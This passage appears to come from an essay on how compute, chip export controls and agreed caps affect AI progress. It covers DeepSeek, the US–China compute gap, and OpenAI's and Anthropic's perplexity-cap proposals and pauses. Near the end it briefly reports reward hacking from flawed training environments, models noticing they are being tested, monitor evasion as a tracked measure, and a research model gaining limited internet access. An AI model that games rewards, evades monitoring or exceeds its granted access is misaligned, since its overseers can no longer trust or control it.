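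DeepMind worked with TLO on stricter rules for a later version, which had to use the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, although each could count as up to three on the game's own counter. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that this version ranked above 99.8% of active human players. This was much better evidence of strategy than the 5–0 victories, because the new rules closed the most obvious loopholes.

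OpenAI Five, the *Dota 2* program that Chollet criticised for its 45,000 years of practice, at first reacted in 80 milliseconds, faster than people can. Before a public match in 2018, OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds. It reported no change in how the program played, and attributed the program's strength to teamwork. Changing a limit and measuring again is a good way to find out whether the limited ability explains the success. But this limit applied only to reactions, and OpenAI Five kept the advantage of receiving the position and health of every visible unit as numbers.

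### Whether models spend a budget sensibly

Most benchmarks give a system a separate allowance for each task, so it never has to decide which tasks are worth the resources. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts six problems under one budget. Suppose the budget is ten units, and three problems take two units each, two take three, and one takes ten. A model that starts with the ten-unit problem can solve only that one, while a model that skips it can solve four.

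The problems came from mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, and the team didn't tell the models which was which. The team limited tokens when models worked without tools, and actions when they had them. Because some models write far more than others, it set each budget at 20% or 80% of what that model used without a limit. This puts every model under similar pressure, but it gives a wordy model a larger budget, so the results don't show which model does the most with the same budget.

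The team also ran each model on every problem separately at several budgets, and used the results to calculate the best way to divide the shared budget. This ideal division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Some gap was almost guaranteed, because the calculation used the model's measured success rate on each problem at each budget, while the model had to guess those rates.

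The pattern of failures on problems the models had solved individually is better evidence. With the tight budget, models most often missed these problems because they had used up the budget on others. With the looser one, they more often gave up after making partial progress. In a smaller experiment with three models and tight action budgets, at least one simple fixed rule for sharing the budget did better than the model's own choices in six of nine cases, though no rule was best across all three subjects.

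Models with almost equal general ability differed in how well they divided a single budget among tasks. Among models whose combined scores on more than fifty benchmarks were within two points of each other, the share of the ideal result they lost differed by as much as 60.6 percentage points. Giving each task a separate budget would not have revealed this difference.

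## Limits imposed by governments and by agreement

Unlike teams that enter a contest, Chinese AI developers didn't choose the limits they work under and can't drop them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which chips companies may sell them, in order to hold Chinese AI back. Yet a little over two years later, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a strong model that had cost remarkably little to train, and many people concluded that the chip shortage had made the laboratory inventive. American laboratories and legislators are now discussing limits on American AI, also to slow progress, so the Chinese case is relevant to them.

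### The chips DeepSeek could buy

The 2022 US rules barred sales to China of chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips at very high speeds. Nvidia kept selling to China by making the H800, which calculated as fast as its leading H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The US government barred the H800 a year later, after Chinese companies had stocked up on it.

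DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s for about two months, or 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which DeepSeek-V3 beat on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

Much of the saving came from mixture of experts, the design that Kimi K2 also uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them to process each token, which takes roughly an eighteenth of the calculation that using all of them would.

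Compressed attention saves memory when the model runs. A transformer keeps a key and a value (the information that a token passes on) for each token so that later tokens can attend to it. With standard attention, DeepSeek-V3 would keep 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. Instead, it stores a summary of 576 numbers and computes the keys and values from it. For a text of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes a number, this cuts the memory needed from about 400 gigabytes, enough to fill five H800s, to about 7 gigabytes.

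DeepSeek also did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which take twice the memory and about twice the time. The 8-bit format has only eight values from 1 up to 2, so 1.3 is rounded to 1.25. These rounding errors can build up in a long sum, so DeepSeek moved the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 multiplications.

Mixture-of-experts models, 8-bit formats and compressed attention were not developed in response to slow links between chips. Google, which had plenty of chips, trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters in 2021. Nvidia, Arm and Intel proposed the 8-bit formats in 2022, and the H100 has circuits for them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that compressed attention began with a young researcher's own interest in how attention designs had evolved. Chip shortages and large electricity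 bills both make all three methods more attractive.

The work that did respond to the restriction was less famous. A token's experts may sit on different chips, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage this traffic, and arranged for calculation to continue at the same time. The engineering was impressive, but much of it went into making up for the H800 being slower than the H100.

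Liang saw the shortage as a hindrance. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem had always been the bans on advanced chips, not money. He also guessed that the best Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, because less efficient models and training doubled the compute they needed and less efficient use of data doubled it again. So DeepSeek's early efficiency work was partly an effort to catch up with more efficient foreign laboratories.

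### How large the shortage is

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated from satellite pictures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of the largest data centres in China. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, it holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 81,000 H100s. That is 40 times what DeepSeek-V3 needed. China has the electricity for more, but Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same power.

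Huawei will ship less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, mainly because it can't get enough of the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable memory that China will make in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

The national total is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts it at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates 4.6 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and expects 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The unit is also rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so an H800 counts as a full H100 even though the restriction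 was meant to slow its links to other chips.

The limit also leaves China with access to American chips. IFP expects chips designed by American companies to provide about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, through smuggling, foreign cloud services and legal sales. Since January the US government has been willing to consider applications to export Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H800. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, has proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10% of America's.

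The restrictions have also changed what Chinese companies build. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, they have put great effort into their own chips, which now run popular models and have begun to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim alongside a leaked transcript in which Liang discusses Huawei's systems. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips.

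### Efficient, but faster?

Chinese laboratories clearly became efficient. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at 4 cents a puzzle. Eight months earlier, a lower score had cost $31 a puzzle. But prices also fell steeply for American models, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly in line with the general trend in costs. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favours the controls, so he isn't neutral, but the trend is real.

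It is much harder to check whether these laboratories progressed faster than they would have with more chips. The most useful evidence is the distance between Chinese models and the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would probably match American models that year, but it didn't. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, the best of which are open-weight, have trailed by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add two months to that gap, because American laboratories tend to keep their best models longer before release.

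The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how abilities have grown with compute, IFP calculates that the American laboratories should be about 13 months ahead. The Chinese laboratories are roughly six months closer than that, and someone who believes scarcity spurs innovation could cite those six months as evidence.

IFP attributes Chinese laboratories' gains to distillation from the outputs of American models. It bases its estimate partly on the distillation experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk describes a broader advantage it calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another. A laboratory a few months behind can buy older training data cheaply and already knows which ideas worked. ChinaTalk doubts that ingenuity explains much, because laboratories with more compute can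 test more ideas and American companies can use whatever Chinese ones publish.

If scarcity produced a method that everyone adopted, the method would speed up the whole field without narrowing the gap. The gap can therefore show whether scarcity helped Chinese laboratories relative to their rivals, but not whether it helped AI research in general.

There may soon be a better test of how much Chinese models depend on American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If Chinese models now fall more than seven months behind, they were depending on American ones; otherwise, their own methods deserve more of the credit. The result will be hard to interpret, since resellers still offer access through foreign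 proxies, and a model's actions in a programming task remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

Statements by Chinese researchers also count against the idea that scarcity sped up their progress. In January 2026 several of them played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI put a massive amount of compute into next-generation research, while his own team was stretched thin just serving customers. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge to having used less training compute, and promises to use more. These researchers want more chips, so they would have reason to say this in any case. But opponents of caps worry about exactly this kind of shortage, which falls first on exploratory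 research, and on balance the evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories became more efficient but moved more slowly than they would have with unrestricted access to chips.

### Caps meant to slow AI down

People who want AI to progress more slowly and people who want it to progress faster both need to know which resources progress can do without, and they would run the same experiment to find out. If researchers can make up for missing compute with better ideas, a compute cap would slow progress less than its supporters hoped, and a laboratory in a hurry could adopt one without falling far behind. If they can't, a cap would slow progress effectively, and a laboratory in a race would be foolish to impose one on itself.

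They also have to apply the answer consistently. It is awkward to argue both that export controls only made Chinese laboratories stronger and that a similar cap would cripple American ones. The best defence of holding both views is that only followers can build on the work of laboratories ahead of them. The capped ARC teams were followers too, because they built on uncapped models. If that is right, a cap on the leading laboratories would slow progress more than the Chinese experience suggests.

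ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would still give up less of the lead than people expect, because each step in ability takes several times more compute than the last. By its figures, 16 times the compute is worth 13 months. That is four doublings, so halving compute would lose roughly three months of lead. It adds that Chinese models would be 13 or 14 months behind if they had nobody to follow, so an American slowdown would slow them as well. The economists' formula for compute and labour implies a larger loss, because a laboratory with half the compute would work about 30% more slowly for as long as the cap lasts, and the loss would keep growing.

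A cap on compute also has to cover the compute that drives progress. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic has disclosed training most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and guessed that much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. So a limit on the size of training runs might have changed very little, but a limit on all of Anthropic's compute, including what its experiments and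 AI researchers use, could have mattered a lot.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to cap the total compute a company spends on improving its models' abilities. A company would have a strong incentive to relabel such work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let work that improves abilities escape the cap, and they accept that the boundary will be fuzzy. The simplest rule would count all of a company's work toward the cap, but that would leave less compute for safety research.

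Anthropic has tried limiting AI's contribution to AI research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If METR's guess is right, this rule targets the source of the speed-up, but Anthropic itself decides which research is forbidden and which is permitted safety work.

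### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could change as safety methods improved. They suggested using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the measure. The idea came from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

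Perplexity is another way of writing the loss that developers have tracked since before the scaling laws. If a model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$ in a test text of $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 and a loss of about 0.69. It is as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own internal code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. After OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, its models began to solve open mathematical problems in quick succession. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know which. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser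 mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not a suggested limit. Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

The case for perplexity is that it changes with a model's general ability and doesn't go out of date as benchmarks do. It also reflects better algorithms, which a compute cap does not. But it has obvious faults as a legal or contractual limit. Pachocki lists several, including that laboratories test on different text and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has also objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

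Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but thought loss alone would make a poor limit. Kaplan's best evidence uses OpenAI's models. The capability figures come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks:

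| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in what they can do. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories into more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning riskier because a flawed reward can teach a model to chase points in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company believes faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

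IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports test results that support Kaplan's concern. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model grew, from a score of 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If laboratories responded to a cap by giving smaller models more reinforcement learning, those models might be as capable as larger ones but behave worse. Kaplan warns, though, that larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested.

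The reply is strongest against a limit on loss alone, but OpenAI proposed something slightly different. Pachocki had already written that step-by-step reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity, and both OpenAI essays propose using other measurements too. The real disagreement is about what reinforcement learning does. Pachocki calls it a way to draw out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining, in which case a limit on pretraining would eventually limit the gains from reinforcement learning too. Kaplan treats it as a source of large gains in its own right.

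OpenAI's history suggests that each is right about a different period. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, while the models became far more useful. Suppose laboratories had agreed in 2023 not to train models to a loss below 0.90. They could still have built o1 and o3, and the agreement would have redirected research they were about to redirect anyway. In 2026 it would have been a severe constraint, because it would have ruled out the model with a loss of 0.76. A cap of this kind could therefore have shifted effort for a couple of years and then slowed progress, unless reinforcement learning on the older base model had improved results much more than it did.

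Kaplan would track a model's ability after all training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. Tracking several measures leaves companies fewer unmeasured areas to shift effort into, but rivals would have to agree on each added measure.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI has already paused some of its own work. Axios reported on 18 August that it was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it uses this to argue for common standards. It has not published an estimate of how large that disadvantage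 was. Brockman has also said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, but that work is not model training.

The effect of the pauses on OpenAI's progress is unknown. The release dates don't reveal a delay. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates GPT-5.5 to April, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November. But an eleven-day stop is short compared with the two or three months between releases, and each release reflects work done long before it. OpenAI dropped a planned September launch, but the Wall Street Journal attributed that to the model doing worse on safety tests. Pachocki's loss figures fall steeply in 2026, which he attributes mainly to years of investment in research and compute, and that trend was strong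 enough to hide a short interruption.

Anthropic's current delay is longer, at least six weeks. It has moved the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January and transferred dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security. Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the fair complaint that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts, and that the company kept releasing products in the meantime.

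A laboratory could make such a pause informative at little extra expense. Before pausing, it would give an outside auditor a monthly forecast of its loss and capability index for the next six months, assuming no pause. The auditor would later compare the forecast with the actual results. If the results fell behind the forecast and then caught up, that would mean the researchers had used the time well on smaller experiments. If the results stayed behind by the full length of the pause, that would mean they had lost all of that time. The forecast might be wrong for other reasons, so one pause would be weak evidence, but laboratories now pause often enough to collect several such comparisons.
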